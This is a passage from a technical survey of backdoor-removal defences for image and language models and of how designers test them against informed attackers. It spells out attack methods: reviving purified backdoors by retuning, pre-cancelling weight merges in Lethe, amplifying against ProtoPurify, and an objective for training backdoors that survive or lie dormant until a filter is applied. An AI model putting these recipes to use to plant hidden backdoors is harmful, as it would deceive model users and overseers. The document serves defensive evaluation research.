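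The name "query-based" also somewhat understates the access the attack needs. The training compares the purified model with a retuned copy of it, which an attacker who can only submit images can't make. A more realistic attacker would train φ on a model they had purified themselves. In a test of this approach, perturbations made for one defence reached an average ASR of 32.1% on models purified with the other defences.

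### Paths between models

Why exact purification holds up better than other defences may have to do with where each one leaves the weights. Let W₀ be the backdoored model's weights and W₁ the purified model's. Min and colleagues mixed the two,

W_t = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁,

and measured the ASR of each mixture. At t = 1 the model is fully purified, and at t = 0 it is the original backdoored model.

When a model purified by an ordinary defence was mixed with the backdoored model, the attack success rate had risen above 20% by the time the backdoored model supplied somewhat more than half of the weight. With exact purification, the rate stayed at 2% or less until that share passed 80%. Ordinary defences apparently stop as soon as the trigger fails, when a few training steps can still restore the backdoor.

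Path-aware minimisation (PAM) tries to push the weights further away. The defender starts with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF and a set of clean images. In each training step, they do the following:

1. Take the current weights W and move a distance s back towards the backdoored model: W̃ = W + s(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at W̃, with the reconstructed triggers labelled correctly.
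3. Apply that gradient to W.

The triggers still work to some extent at W̃, so the gradient there keeps pushing the model away from the backdoor. At W the triggers may already fail, which leaves almost nothing to learn from.

In the CIFAR-10 test above, PAM had an average ASR of 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% after. Accuracy fell from 94.57% in the backdoored models to 92.68%. Simply combining BTI-DBF with FT-SAM left ASRs between 92.01% and 100% after retuning. The difference supports the path-based explanation, because PAM used the same reconstructed triggers and differed mainly in where it computed its gradients.

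PAM was less effective on Tiny ImageNet. ASR after retuning averaged 7.48% and reached 14.26% for SSBA, and accuracy fell by almost five points. Against the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, a larger step size s lowered ASR after retuning, from 33.29% with s = 0.1 to 10.06% with 0.3 and 2.69% with 0.5. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a real defender wouldn't know which attack they were facing. The proposed rule is to choose s so that clean accuracy stays above a set threshold, such as 92%.

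### Later tests of retuning

PAM did much worse when another group tested it. Zhenqian Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran both of Min and colleagues' attacks on ResNet-18 models with ten different CIFAR-10 backdoors. The averages were:

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | ASR, original trigger (%) | ASR after retuning (%) | ASR, query-based attack (%) |
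|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact purification | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |

Part of the difference comes from harder backdoors. PAM depends on reconstructed triggers, which are poor when the trigger's features are mixed with ordinary ones. It left Adap-Blend with an ASR of 54.70% even before retuning. But PAM also did worse on BadNets, the simplest backdoor, where retuning brought the ASR to 58.10%, against 3.90% in the original paper. ANP did better here, with an ASR of 3.60% against 100% in Min and colleagues' test. Retuning results evidently depend a lot on the details of the backdoored network and the procedure.

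The bottom row is the group's own defence, BI-BAU. It retrains the whole network on perturbed inputs that the backdoored network assigns to the target label but the network being purified still classifies correctly. Real triggers likewise fool a backdoored network but not a clean one. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't select perturbations this way. In a test with four backdoors, it left an ASR of 5.32% before retuning and 65.67% after, compared with 1.60% and 5.50% for BI-BAU. In the main comparison, BI-BAU lowered accuracy by about six points.

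Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues also tested attacks that prepare before the defence and retune after it. They trained stronger versions of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch in which triggered images have nearly the same features as real target-class images. BI-BAU kept the average ASR at 7.70% after retuning, but accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. An attacker who can't restore the backdoor may therefore still force the defender to give up a lot of accuracy to remove it.

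Their measurements also cast doubt on the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). SAU had a low score for BadNets, 0.1730, but its ASR rose to 96.90% after retuning, while ANP scored 0.6174 and its ASR rose only to 3.60%. These scores are BECs passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, because the coefficient can be negative. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues treat a score near zero as a sign of a nearly clean model. With an ordinary sigmoid, however, a clean model would score 0.5, and a score near zero would mean that the purified model resembles the backdoored one even less than a clean model does.

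Even exact purification didn't always withstand retuning, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 70.80% for Refool, a backdoor triggered by reflections. The retuning images may have been enough to teach the model that backdoor almost from scratch. If so, PAM's 82.50% ASR for the same trigger is not strong evidence that PAM left part of the backdoor in the model.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) found a clear example of this in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to adapt a large language model to a task. An adapter adds BA to a weight matrix, where A and B are two thin matrices, and the defence projects the trigger's direction out of B. The original trigger then had an ASR of 0%. After one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, the ASR was between 91.7% and 100% for most of the defences tested. The clean base model, trained on the same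 five examples, was still at 0% after one epoch but reached 100% after two, so only the one-epoch result distinguishes a suppressed backdoor from a missing one.

Other follow-ups are harder to interpret because they lack this comparison with a clean model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models treated with two pruning defences regained high ASRs after retraining on as few as 50 poisoned samples, while ASR rose much more slowly in models treated with its own method, OrthoPurify. The experiment includes an undefended model but no clean one, so its results rank the defences but don't show whether any removed the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that its purified traffic-sign models stayed below 50% ASR in half of its tests with a query-based attack. Clean traffic-sign models averaged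 50.87% under Zhu, Liang and Wu's query-based attack, so a rate near 50% may not indicate a backdoor, though the two attacks differ in detail.

### An inserted layer leaves the backdoor in the weights

None of these studies tested a neural polarizer, but some of their findings still apply to it. Zhu and colleagues freeze the original weights, so the layers before the inserted filter produce the same features as in the backdoored network, and the trigger's signal reaches the filter at full strength. If enough of that signal gets through, the frozen layers after the filter can still turn it into the target label.

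The polarizer is therefore suppression by design. Anyone who can edit the purified model can delete the layer, which restores the backdoor without any retraining. This is harmless if the attacker can only submit images. It matters more if the owner later retrains the model, filter included, on data that contains a few poisoned images. For the filter u = Am + b, where m holds the incoming channel values, the gradient of the loss with respect to A is

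∇_A L = (∇_u L)mᵀ.

Since m still contains the trigger's signal, training on triggered images with the target label can change A so that it lets the signal through again. Fu and Gao prove a similar result for adapters. Projecting the trigger out of B leaves its signal in the output of A, and training can use that signal to rebuild the missing direction. They measured a gradient toward rebuilding it in all 168 modules of the model they examined. The number of poisoned images needed to undo a polarizer is unknown.

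The BEC would be almost useless here. Every layer before the filter contributes exactly 1 because nothing in it has changed. If the average covers 17 layers and the filter sits before the second-to-last, 15 of them contribute 1, so the BEC is at least 15/17 ≈ 0.88 unless the last two are negative. A filter that blocked every variant of the trigger would get nearly the same score as one that blocked none. Measuring only the layers after the filter would be more informative.

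Whether an attacker can get past the polarizer by altering the trigger depends on the trained matrix A. If A completely cancels the direction v in which the trigger shifts the features, a stronger signal along v doesn't help the attacker. But if A only shrinks the signal, for example to a twentieth (Av = 0.05v), a trigger that produces a signal 20 times as strong would work as before.

As long as the perturbed images get their true labels, the training losses don't favour cancelling the perturbation's effect completely over shrinking it. An attacker who trained the network could also try to make the early layers so sensitive that a slightly stronger trigger produces a much stronger signal. A trigger usually shifts the features in several directions, so if the filter blocks only the direction that the original trigger uses most, a variant may still work by shifting them in another.

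None of this proves that a small change to the trigger would revive a backdoor behind a polarizer. The features before the layer are intact, but an attacker can change them only by changing the image, and a simple perturbation in feature space may require a large change to the pixels. The polarizer's training might also help against this attack. A change of up to 0.05 per value in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of at most 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8, which is just inside the training bound of 3 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. However, the training covers only the changes that its five-step search finds, and that search starts from clean images, not triggered ones.

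i-BAU and SAU also train against adversarial perturbations, with the whole network free to change, and white-box attacks still reached 84.77% and 91.48% against them. A single trained layer is unlikely to do much better, so a white-box attack on a polarizer would probably succeed often. On CIFAR-10 it would succeed often against a clean model too, and only the difference between the two would show whether the attacker had got the backdoor back.

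## How authors of recent backdoor filters test against informed attackers

Designers of backdoor defences now often test them against an attacker who knows the defence. This section examines five such tests, published between 2024 and 2026. In each, the attacker changes the backdoor to counter the defence before releasing the model. The attack success rate (ASR) after purification usually rises by a few points, and sometimes by more than ten. None of the five attackers ran the purification while training the backdoor, so the results give little evidence about an attacker who does.

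Like the neural polarizer, BadActs and PurMM filter a model's internal features without changing its weights. The other three defences, DUP, Lethe and ProtoPurify, change the weights.

### Filters that act on internal features

BadActs protects text classifiers. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, observed that a trigger pushes the outputs of certain neurons outside their usual range. They therefore give each neuron a lower and an upper limit and clip any value that falls outside. To find the limits, they start with very wide ranges and use clean text to minimise

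average of [ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x)]² + λ · Σ_l ‖u_l − v_l‖,

where g_c(x) is the model's score for class c without clipping, ḡ_c(x) is the score with clipping, and u_l and v_l are the upper and lower limits in layer l. The first term keeps the scores on clean text unchanged, and the second makes the ranges narrow. The complete defence also has a detector, which counts how many neurons are more than three standard deviations from their clean average. It clips only the inputs with unusually many.

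The adaptive test used BERT, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker wanted negative reviews labelled positive and had four kinds of trigger: rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. To prepare for BadActs, the attacker added a penalty to the training loss:

250 · Σᵢ |rᵢ(triggered) − rᵢ(clean)|,

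where rᵢ is the output of neuron i. This is a simple relative of the feature-matching attacks on image classifiers. Yi and colleagues report accuracy on triggered reviews, but there are only two classes and every triggered review is negative, so the ASR is 100% minus that accuracy:

| Trigger | ASR after clipping, ordinary backdoor (%) | ASR after clipping, prepared backdoor (%) | Same error in a model without a backdoor (%) |
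|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 18.86 | 25.00 | 9.76 |
| Fixed sentence | 31.25 | 32.68 | 18.42 |
| Biblical style | 53.73 | 61.62 | 19.63 |
| Sentence structure | 42.76 | 56.36 | 18.20 |

Yi and colleagues call BadActs resistant because the attacker's preparation made only a moderate difference. But the ASR was already high without it, and with it two of the four triggers worked on most reviews. The backdoor isn't responsible for every success, since even a clean classifier misclassifies about a fifth of reviews rewritten in biblical style (last column).

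The test also left out the detector. Its figures for the ordinary backdoors are identical to those Yi and colleagues report for a version that clips every input. In the complete defence, a triggered review that the detector misses reaches the classifier unclipped, and the attacker's penalty reduces the abnormalities that the detector counts. The complete defence may therefore perform worse than the version in the table.

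When Yi and colleagues looked at why the attack hadn't done better, they found that triggered reviews had moved much closer to clean ones overall, but some neurons remained far outside their normal range. The penalty allows this because it adds up the differences over all neurons, so training can lower the total by adjusting thousands of neurons that have little to do with the backdoor, without changing the few that carry it, which are the ones clipping affects.

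A stronger attacker would estimate the limits on a private copy, then train the model to output the target label even when its activations are clipped. Clipping leaves the gradient unchanged for values within the limits and sets it to zero for values outside them. The attacker could avoid the zero gradients by treating clipping as the identity function in the backward pass, as in BPDA.

PurMM filters images in models that answer questions about pictures. Such a model turns a picture into a grid of tokens, each a list of numbers describing one small patch, and its attention weights set how much each token influences the answer. Jiang, Liang and colleagues, in *PurMM*, found that in backdoored models the trigger's tokens attract far too much attention, especially in the deeper layers. Their filter works as follows:

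1. Run the model and record the average attention that each image token receives in each layer.
2. In each layer, sort the tokens into clusters by attention and mark the cluster with the most.
3. Discard any marked token that isn't at or next to a token marked in the deeper half of the layers.
4. Set the remaining marked tokens to zero and generate the answer again.

The trigger was a small black square in the centre of the picture. On science questions, PurMM cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored LLaVA model from 99.55% to 0.84%, while accuracy on questions without the trigger fell from 87.26% to 84.63%. The model also answered 83.94% of the triggered questions correctly. PurMM was less effective on a second model, InternVL, where the ASR was still 31.52% on questions about diagrams and 27.30% on photo captions.

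In the adaptive test, the attacker knows that PurMM looks for concentrated attention and tries to spread attention over several triggers. The attack success rate was 2.93% with two identical squares placed symmetrically and 3.57% with three squares placed randomly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot feasibly evade PurMM by dispersing attention.

Two hand-chosen layouts can't support that conclusion. The training did not discourage the model from attending to the squares, so three squares may have produced three obvious places to delete. The test also used the combination of model and dataset on which PurMM had worked best. In a separate experiment on trigger types, Jiang and colleagues replaced the square with a logo, which raised the ASR to 5.80%, higher than with either layout designed to evade the filter.

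The attacker in Jiang and colleagues' threat model fine-tunes the model before uploading it, and so could add a penalty on the attention that trigger tokens receive. The attacker could also blend a faint pattern over the whole picture, leaving no small group of tokens to remove. Jiang and colleagues exclude such triggers from their threat model because small local ones are more effective and easier to use. That is a reasonable limit on their claims, but an attacker who has read the paper has good reason to use the excluded triggers.

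### The same penalty against a method that edits weights

DUP's designers tested it with nearly the same penalty that Yi and colleagues used, on the same kind of model and the same film reviews. DUP first flags suspicious inputs and then trains the model to unlearn whatever they have in common. Its detector gives each input x a score,

S(x) = 0.9 · D(x) + 0.1 · G(x).

D(x) measures how far the input's features are from those of clean text, in the three layers that best separate the classes. G(x) measures how much a single direction dominates the changes in the features from one layer to the next. The detector flags any input that scores above a threshold, which about 5% of clean inputs exceed.

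To unlearn the backdoor, the defender copies the model and trains a small LoRA adapter on the copy. The training rewards the copy for producing different outputs from the original on flagged inputs and for labelling clean inputs correctly. The defender therefore has to receive some triggered inputs before removing the backdoor.

The penalty in *DUP* pulls the features of triggered reviews towards those of real positive reviews, again with a weight of 250. These are the ASRs after purification:

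| Trigger | Ordinary backdoor (%) | Prepared backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 1.64 | 3.51 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Biblical style | 5.81 | 12.28 |
| Sentence structure | 5.48 | 8.44 |

The results look much better than those for BadActs. Even the highest, 12.28%, may not reflect a surviving backdoor, since the clean classifier in Yi and colleagues' tests mislabelled 19.63% of negative reviews written in biblical style. This comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models separately.

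DUP credits the layer-to-layer measure, G(x), with still exposing triggered inputs after the attacker had hidden them from the distance measure. This is doubtful, because G(x) makes up only a tenth of the score, and in DUP's own experiments on ordinary backdoors in BERT, removing it lowered the detector's performance by about one point at most (on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing). The adaptive test reports accuracy and ASR but not how many of the prepared inputs the detector flagged.

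More likely, the unlearning doesn't need a very good detector. With ordinary backdoors, the detector missed 32.13% of the reviews in biblical style and 43.97% of those with the trigger structure, yet unlearning from the ones it caught brought both attack success rates below 6%. An attacker would probably have to hide almost every triggered input from the detector.

*DUP* doesn't test the obvious attack, which is to penalise S(x) itself instead of a general distance between features. The attacker can do this because S(x) is differentiable. If the attack worked, the flagged inputs would mostly be false alarms, and the defender would have little to unlearn from.

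DUP also reports its own run of BadActs, with the detector set to flag 5% of clean inputs instead of 20%. The ASR was 37.83% for the rare words and 53.86% for the fixed sentence, about 19 and 23 points higher than the 18.86% and 31.25% that Yi and colleagues reported for the complete defence. These gaps between two groups' tests of the same defence are several times larger than the effect of the adaptive attack on the same triggers, so a rise of a few points in one group's test is hard to interpret.

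### Cancelling a weight edit in advance

Lethe and ProtoPurify both change a model's weights by a calculation that an attacker can partly predict. Both papers therefore test against attackers who alter the weights in the opposite direction before handing over the model.

In *Lethe*, a user sends a language model and some training data to a company for fine-tuning, and the company returns a backdoored model. The user then fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on a small clean part of the data, 10% by default, and merges the two. In the simplest form of merging, the result is a weighted average:

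θ_merged = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_returned

By default, Lethe uses a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. It also picks keywords from the user's text and appends their dictionary definitions to the prompt, which should draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The adaptive attacker knows about the merging, trains a clean model too, and subtracts it from the backdoored one before returning it. The test used a backdoor with several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, in models that label the emotion in Twitter messages:

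| Model | ASR without defence, ordinary attack (%) | ASR without defence, prepared attack (%) | ASR after Lethe, prepared attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9 | 96.4 | 13.1 |
| GPT-J | 98.9 | 87.1 | 9.9 |
| Llama | 99.7 | 70.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama-2 | 100 | 100 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 100 | 100 | 10.6 |

The text of both the preprint and the published version says the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.70% to 8.59%, but these figures come from two different attacks. On Llama, the ordinary attack had an ASR of 99.7%, while the prepared attack's ASR fell from 70.7% to 8.6%. The 8.6% figure is also the lowest of the five final ASRs.

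A better measure of the attacker's preparation is how much more of the backdoor survives because of it. After Lethe, the ordinary attack had an ASR of 3.6% on GPT2-XL, 3.1% on Llama-2 and 1.2% on DeepSeek-R1. Subtracting a clean model, a simple calculation, multiplied these figures by about four to nine, though the backdoor still failed on most inputs.

The published version of *Lethe* adds an attack on the dictionary definitions. The attacker knows which dictionary the defender uses, works out which definitions Lethe will add and embeds the trigger in them. On Llama-2, the ASR after the defence was 13.5%. The paper calls the increase modest. However, merging without any definitions had left an ASR of 12.9% against the ordinary attack, so this attacker seems to have made the definitions useless. Each of the two informed attacks targets one half of the defence, and there is no test of an attacker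 who uses both.

The subtraction could also be more exact. Suppose the attacker wants the merged model to have weights θ*, which contain a working backdoor. For a weighted average, the weights to return are

θ_returned = (θ* − t · θ_clean) / (1 − t).

If t is 0.5, a weight is 0.6 in the clean model and the attacker wants it to be 1.0 after merging, the attacker returns 1.4, because the average of 0.6 and 1.4 is 1.0. The company has the original model and all the user's data, including the part the user will train on, so it can produce a close copy of θ_clean to use in this calculation.

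The returned model must also perform well before merging, or the user will reject it. This requirement may rule out an exact solution. The attacker could look for a compromise by merging after every training step and training until both the returned and merged models behave as intended.

A user could make the cancellation harder by training the clean model on data the company has never seen. Lethe tests 1,600 examples written by GPT-5, but only because real clean data might be unavailable. With these examples, the ordinary attack on Llama-2 succeeded 6.7% of the time and accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 3.1% and 92.9% with real data.

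Several of the same researchers later built ProtoPurify, which needs no clean data for the model's own task. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, start from the finding that different backdoors change a model's weights in similar directions. The defence has four steps:

1. Fine-tune pairs of models from the same starting point, one on clean data and one with a backdoor, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones.
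2. Average about 50 of these differences into a prototype of what a backdoor does to the weights.
3. Compare a suspicious model with several prototypes, choose the closest, and find the layer from which the resemblance becomes strong. Leave the layers below it alone.
4. In the remaining layers, split the changes made by fine-tuning into separate components and shrink those that line up with the prototype.

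The adaptive attacker tries to compensate for step 4 by amplifying the same components in advance. In one version of the test, the attacker knows only the method and has to estimate the prototype, while in the other, the attacker has the defender's leaked prototype.

Strong amplification ruined the attacker's own model. At twice the original strength, the model's output was incoherent. At 1.5 times, its accuracy on clean messages was 48.3%, compared with 93.8% before amplification. Chen and colleagues therefore used a factor of 1.2 for the main test. These are average ASRs over four backdoors in Llama3-8B:

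| Attack | Emotion labels, before → after defence (%) | Film reviews, before → after defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 → 9.7 | 98.3 → 9.8 |
| Amplified, prototype secret | 73.5 → 8.6 | 86.9 → 11.1 |
| Amplified, prototype leaked | 82.9 → 7.8 | 94.3 → 8.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacker has no good choice, because strong amplification destroys the model and the defence neutralises mild amplification. They do show that brute amplification fails. But the table is very little evidence about informed attackers in general, because this attack barely works. It made the backdoors less reliable before any defence was applied, and on average it usually left them no more likely to survive. The attacker with the leaked prototype did slightly worse than the one without it. This suggests that the attack isn't using the extra information properly, as does the similar warning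 sign on Athalye and colleagues' list.

A factor of 1.2 is also small compared with the reduction it must offset. If the defence shrinks a component to a tenth of its strength, amplifying it by 1.2 beforehand leaves 12% of the original strength instead of 10%.

The averages also hide increases in ASR for some backdoors. The ASR of the backdoor with several trigger words rose on both datasets, whether or not the prototype had leaked. On emotion labels, for example, it rose from 6.3% to 10.7% with the leaked prototype. On film reviews, the ASR of BadEdit, an attack that plants the backdoor by editing weights directly, rose from 9.3% to 15.2% with the prototype secret and to 14.2% with it leaked. A real attacker would choose whichever backdoor gained the most, so an average is the wrong summary of this test.

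An attacker could make better use of the prototype in at least three ways. They could amplify a component slightly, retrain on clean data to restore accuracy, and repeat. They could add a training penalty for weight changes that align with the prototype, leaving little for the defence to shrink. Or they could put the backdoor in the lower layers, which ProtoPurify leaves unchanged. These were the layers below the fourth in a test on emotion labels and below the sixth in one on film reviews.

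*Lethe* includes tests with an attack that poisons a model's first layers, but Chen and colleagues didn't include it among their six attacks. The attack might not succeed against ProtoPurify, because ProtoPurify chooses the boundary separately for each model and might place it lower.

### Comparing the five tests

The ranges in the last column cover the four triggers in each test. Lethe's figures are for Llama-2, and ProtoPurify's are the averages above.

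| Defence | What the attacker knows | Purification inside the attack's optimisation? | Adaptive attacks tried | ASR after defence, ordinary → prepared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadActs (features) | That triggers cause unusual activations | No | One penalty | 18.86–53.73 → 25.00–61.62 |
| PurMM (features) | That the filter looks for concentrated attention | No | Two trigger layouts | 0.84 → 2.93 and 3.57 |
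| DUP (weights) | That the detector compares features | No | One penalty | 0.22–5.81 → 0.00–12.28 |
| Lethe (weights and prompt) | The method and, in one test, the dictionary | No | Subtraction; trigger in the definitions | 3.1 → 15.3 and 13.5 |
| ProtoPurify (weights) | The method and, in one test, the prototype | No, one fixed edit | One kind of amplification, at two levels of knowledge | 9.7 → 8.6 and 7.8 (emotions); 9.8 → 11.1 and 8.0 (reviews) |

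PurMM's test is the weakest because the attacker never optimises anything against the filter. The penalties used on BadActs and DUP are better because they change the network, but they minimise a distance that is only loosely related to whether the backdoor will survive. The tests of Lethe are the most informative of the five because both attacks follow from how the defence works, and both made a clear difference. ProtoPurify's test has the best design in principle, with two levels of attacker knowledge, but the attack was too weak to benefit from it.

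An attacker who simulates purification would optimise the result directly. Let f be the model that the attacker releases and P(f) the same model after purification. The attacker would train f to minimise

L(f, clean) + L(P(f), clean) + β · L(P(f), triggered → target).

The first term keeps the released model accurate so that the user accepts it. The second keeps the purified model accurate. The third, weighted by β, rewards a backdoor that still works after purification. A hand-chosen variant tests only one idea for hiding the backdoor, but if one way fails, this training can find another, including ones the defence's designers never thought of.

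An attacker could simulate some of these defences with little compute. Lethe's clean model doesn't depend on the backdoored weights, so the attacker could train it once, in roughly half an hour, and then repeat only the merging. Clipping adds very little computation to each training step, although the attacker would have to update the limits as the model changes. ProtoPurify takes five to ten minutes per model and involves no training once the prototypes exist. DUP would take the most compute to simulate, since the attacker would have to repeat detection and unlearning for each new version of the model.

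A low ASR against such an attack would be much better evidence than any result in the table, but it wouldn't be proof, because the optimisation can get stuck. For example, it could get stuck on PurMM's clustering, which has no useful gradient.

All five attackers also submit the planned trigger without adjusting it to the purified model. For text, they could simply repeat a rare word, combine two triggers or try several biblical paraphrases of the same review until one succeeds. BadActs looks especially vulnerable to the last method. If each paraphrase had an independent 61.62% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 94% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because paraphrases of one review are unlikely to be fully independent.

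## What a test of a backdoor filter should require

Even a test against an informed attacker can miss serious weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they examined from recent machine-learning conferences, using only known techniques. Almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own work. In most cases, accuracy under attack dropped to that of a baseline model, so the defence had added no robustness. Designers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

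Backdoor research may be at a similar point. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences, and finds that about 58% consider an adaptive attacker. Its introduction describes such tests as almost non-existent, which is hard to reconcile with that count. Even if the 58% figure is right, the thirteen broken defences suggest that many of these tests are too weak.

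### What carries over from adversarial examples

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the usual guidance, asks designers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because no experiment could disprove a claim that leaves these out. Stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum, so designers should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and try as hard as they can to break it.

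This advice applies unchanged to backdoor filters. So does a warning against testing a defence with the attack it trained on, since it may have adapted to that attack specifically. The neural polarizer trains on PGD perturbations, so a test that adjusts triggers only with PGD could make it look stronger than it is.

Tramèr and colleagues add that an attack's loss function should be consistent, meaning that a better score always indicates a stronger attack. The penalties that designers used against BadActs and DUP aren't consistent, because they can fall without making the backdoor more likely to survive.

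Other parts of the guidance need changing. Carlini and colleagues exclude backdoors, so their attacker acts only at test time, while a backdoor attacker also acts before the defence exists. They also count an attack as successful whenever an allowed change produces a wrong answer, but in a test of a backdoor filter, a wrong answer may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

They also call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy it and some of the strongest defences don't. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Any list of requirements for backdoor filters has the same limits. It can rule out known mistakes, but somebody still has to study each filter and work out how to beat it.

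### BackdoorBench as a starting point

*BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), is the nearest thing to a standard test for backdoor defences. It implements 20 attacks, including Adap-Blend, and 32 defences, including the neural polarizer. The team ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on four datasets and four types of network, and report 11,492 combinations of attack and defence in total. Anyone can download the poisoned data and the backdoored networks, so a designer can test a new filter on the same models as everybody else.

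The benchmark reveals several problems that a smaller test would miss. It measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that return to their true class, which fell further short of its maximum on datasets with more classes. It also covers poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. As the rate rose, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning defences first went up and then fell sharply, so the highest rate isn't always the hardest for a defence.

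Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may work less well at lower poisoning rates because the backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so training on them changes it little. They base this on an attack whose poisoned images have correct labels. At 5% poisoning, the network classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly before fine-tuning, which then changed it little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. Testing only at 10%, the rate in the polarizer's main experiments, may therefore favour the defence.

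But a high rank on this benchmark is little evidence that a filter would stop an attacker who expects it. Every defence faces the same ready-made attacks, which makes the comparison fair, but nobody has tailored an attack to any of the defences. Wu and colleagues also left out methods with so many steps or settings that others would struggle to reproduce them. An attack that trains a filter inside its own loop has many steps and settings, so this rule would tend to exclude the attacks that matter most here.

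### What the attacker knows and what can stay secret

The attacker acts once before the defender trains the filter and again afterwards, so a test should specify what the attacker knows and can change at each point. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an attack success rate of 2% came from an attacker who had prepared for the filter or one who didn't know about it.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The random seed used to train the polarizer meets both conditions, and the defender can replace it by training another polarizer in a minute. The choice of clean images can also stay secret if the defender has more to choose from. The attacker may still have similar images, so a fair test gives the attacker different images from the same source.

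A defender can't keep the method secret, because the polarizer's design, training losses and perturbation bound are in a published paper and its code is in BackdoorBench. The attacker can also prepare for each of the few positions where the layer works well.

The filter's trained weights are an intermediate case, because the defender can replace them easily but an attacker can train close substitutes. Evaluators should therefore test the filter against one attacker who has these weights and one who doesn't, and report the results separately.

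### Putting the filter's training inside the attack

A prepared attacker trains the backdoor to survive private copies of the filter. They must keep retraining these copies, because a backdoor that beats one frozen polarizer may not beat the one that the defender later trains on the changed network:

1. Train several private polarizers on the current network, each with different clean images and a different random seed.
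2. Train the network for a few epochs with those polarizers held fixed, rewarding it when the trigger works through them.
3. Discard the polarizers, train new ones from the identity, and repeat.
4. At the end, hand the network to a defender who trains a polarizer on images that the attacker has not used.

With f(w) for the network with weights w and f(w, θⱼ) for the same network with private polarizer j inserted, the attacker minimises

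L(f(w), clean) + (1/m) Σⱼ [L(f(w, θⱼ), clean) + β · L(f(w, θⱼ), triggered → target)],

where m is the number of private polarizers and θⱼ is the result of training polarizer j on w. Using several polarizers stops the backdoor from depending on the details of one, much as EOT averages over random draws. If the trigger works through the private polarizers but not through the defender's, the attacker has overfitted and should use more of them or replace them more often.

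Step 2 does not account for how each change in w affects the polarizer's later training. A more exact attack would backpropagate through that training, which takes far more memory. A tester should try this at least on a small scale, since the simpler attack may fail only because its gradient is inaccurate.

The loss above doesn't require the trigger to work without a filter, so the attacker could produce a backdoor that stays dormant until the defender adds a filter. A test should report ASR itself, because the usual Defence Effectiveness Rating wouldn't show this. If the filter raised ASR from 1% to 90% without affecting accuracy, the rating would be 50%, the same as for a filter that does nothing.

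The attack should also be tested, and Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on a model that is known to be weak or has been deliberately weakened. The layer that Zhu and colleagues trained on clean images alone would be a suitable weak filter, since it stopped the BadNets patch but not the other two triggers in that test. An attacker who rehearses properly should be able to get the patch past this layer. If they can't, their failure against the full polarizer is not evidence that the polarizer works.

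### Triggers and labels that the filter didn't train for

Carlini and colleagues say that attack research should stay within the conditions under which a defence claims to be secure. For the polarizer, Zhu and colleagues allow the attacker to manipulate the data or the training and to use several target labels, and they set no limit on the trigger's size. The bound of 3 for CIFAR-10 is only a setting in the filter's training, so it is fair to test the filter with a larger trigger.

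Triggers should differ in kind as well as size, because ten small patches of different colours would test roughly the same thing ten times. Abad and colleagues recommend attacks that are hard to notice in different places, such as the image, the internal features or the weights, and found that only 9 of the 183 papers measured how noticeable their attacks were. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that informed attackers should also create a separate trigger for each image or edit the weights directly.

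The 2023 polarizer uses the runner-up class as its estimate of the attacker's target, so the tester should count how often each class comes second on clean images. One attack can then target the class that comes second least often, and another can target the class that comes second most often, for comparison. A third can target every class. The class-conditional version also needs a test with two triggers, because one could act as a decoy and make it select the wrong filter.

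### Testing again after purification

An attacker whose trigger has stopped working will try another. The simplest changes include moving the patch, enlarging it or blending a picture in more strongly. Wu and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 backdoor planted with a patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. For blended pictures, a stronger trigger at the time of use generally worked better. Those networks had no filter, so the results show only which changes are worth trying against one.

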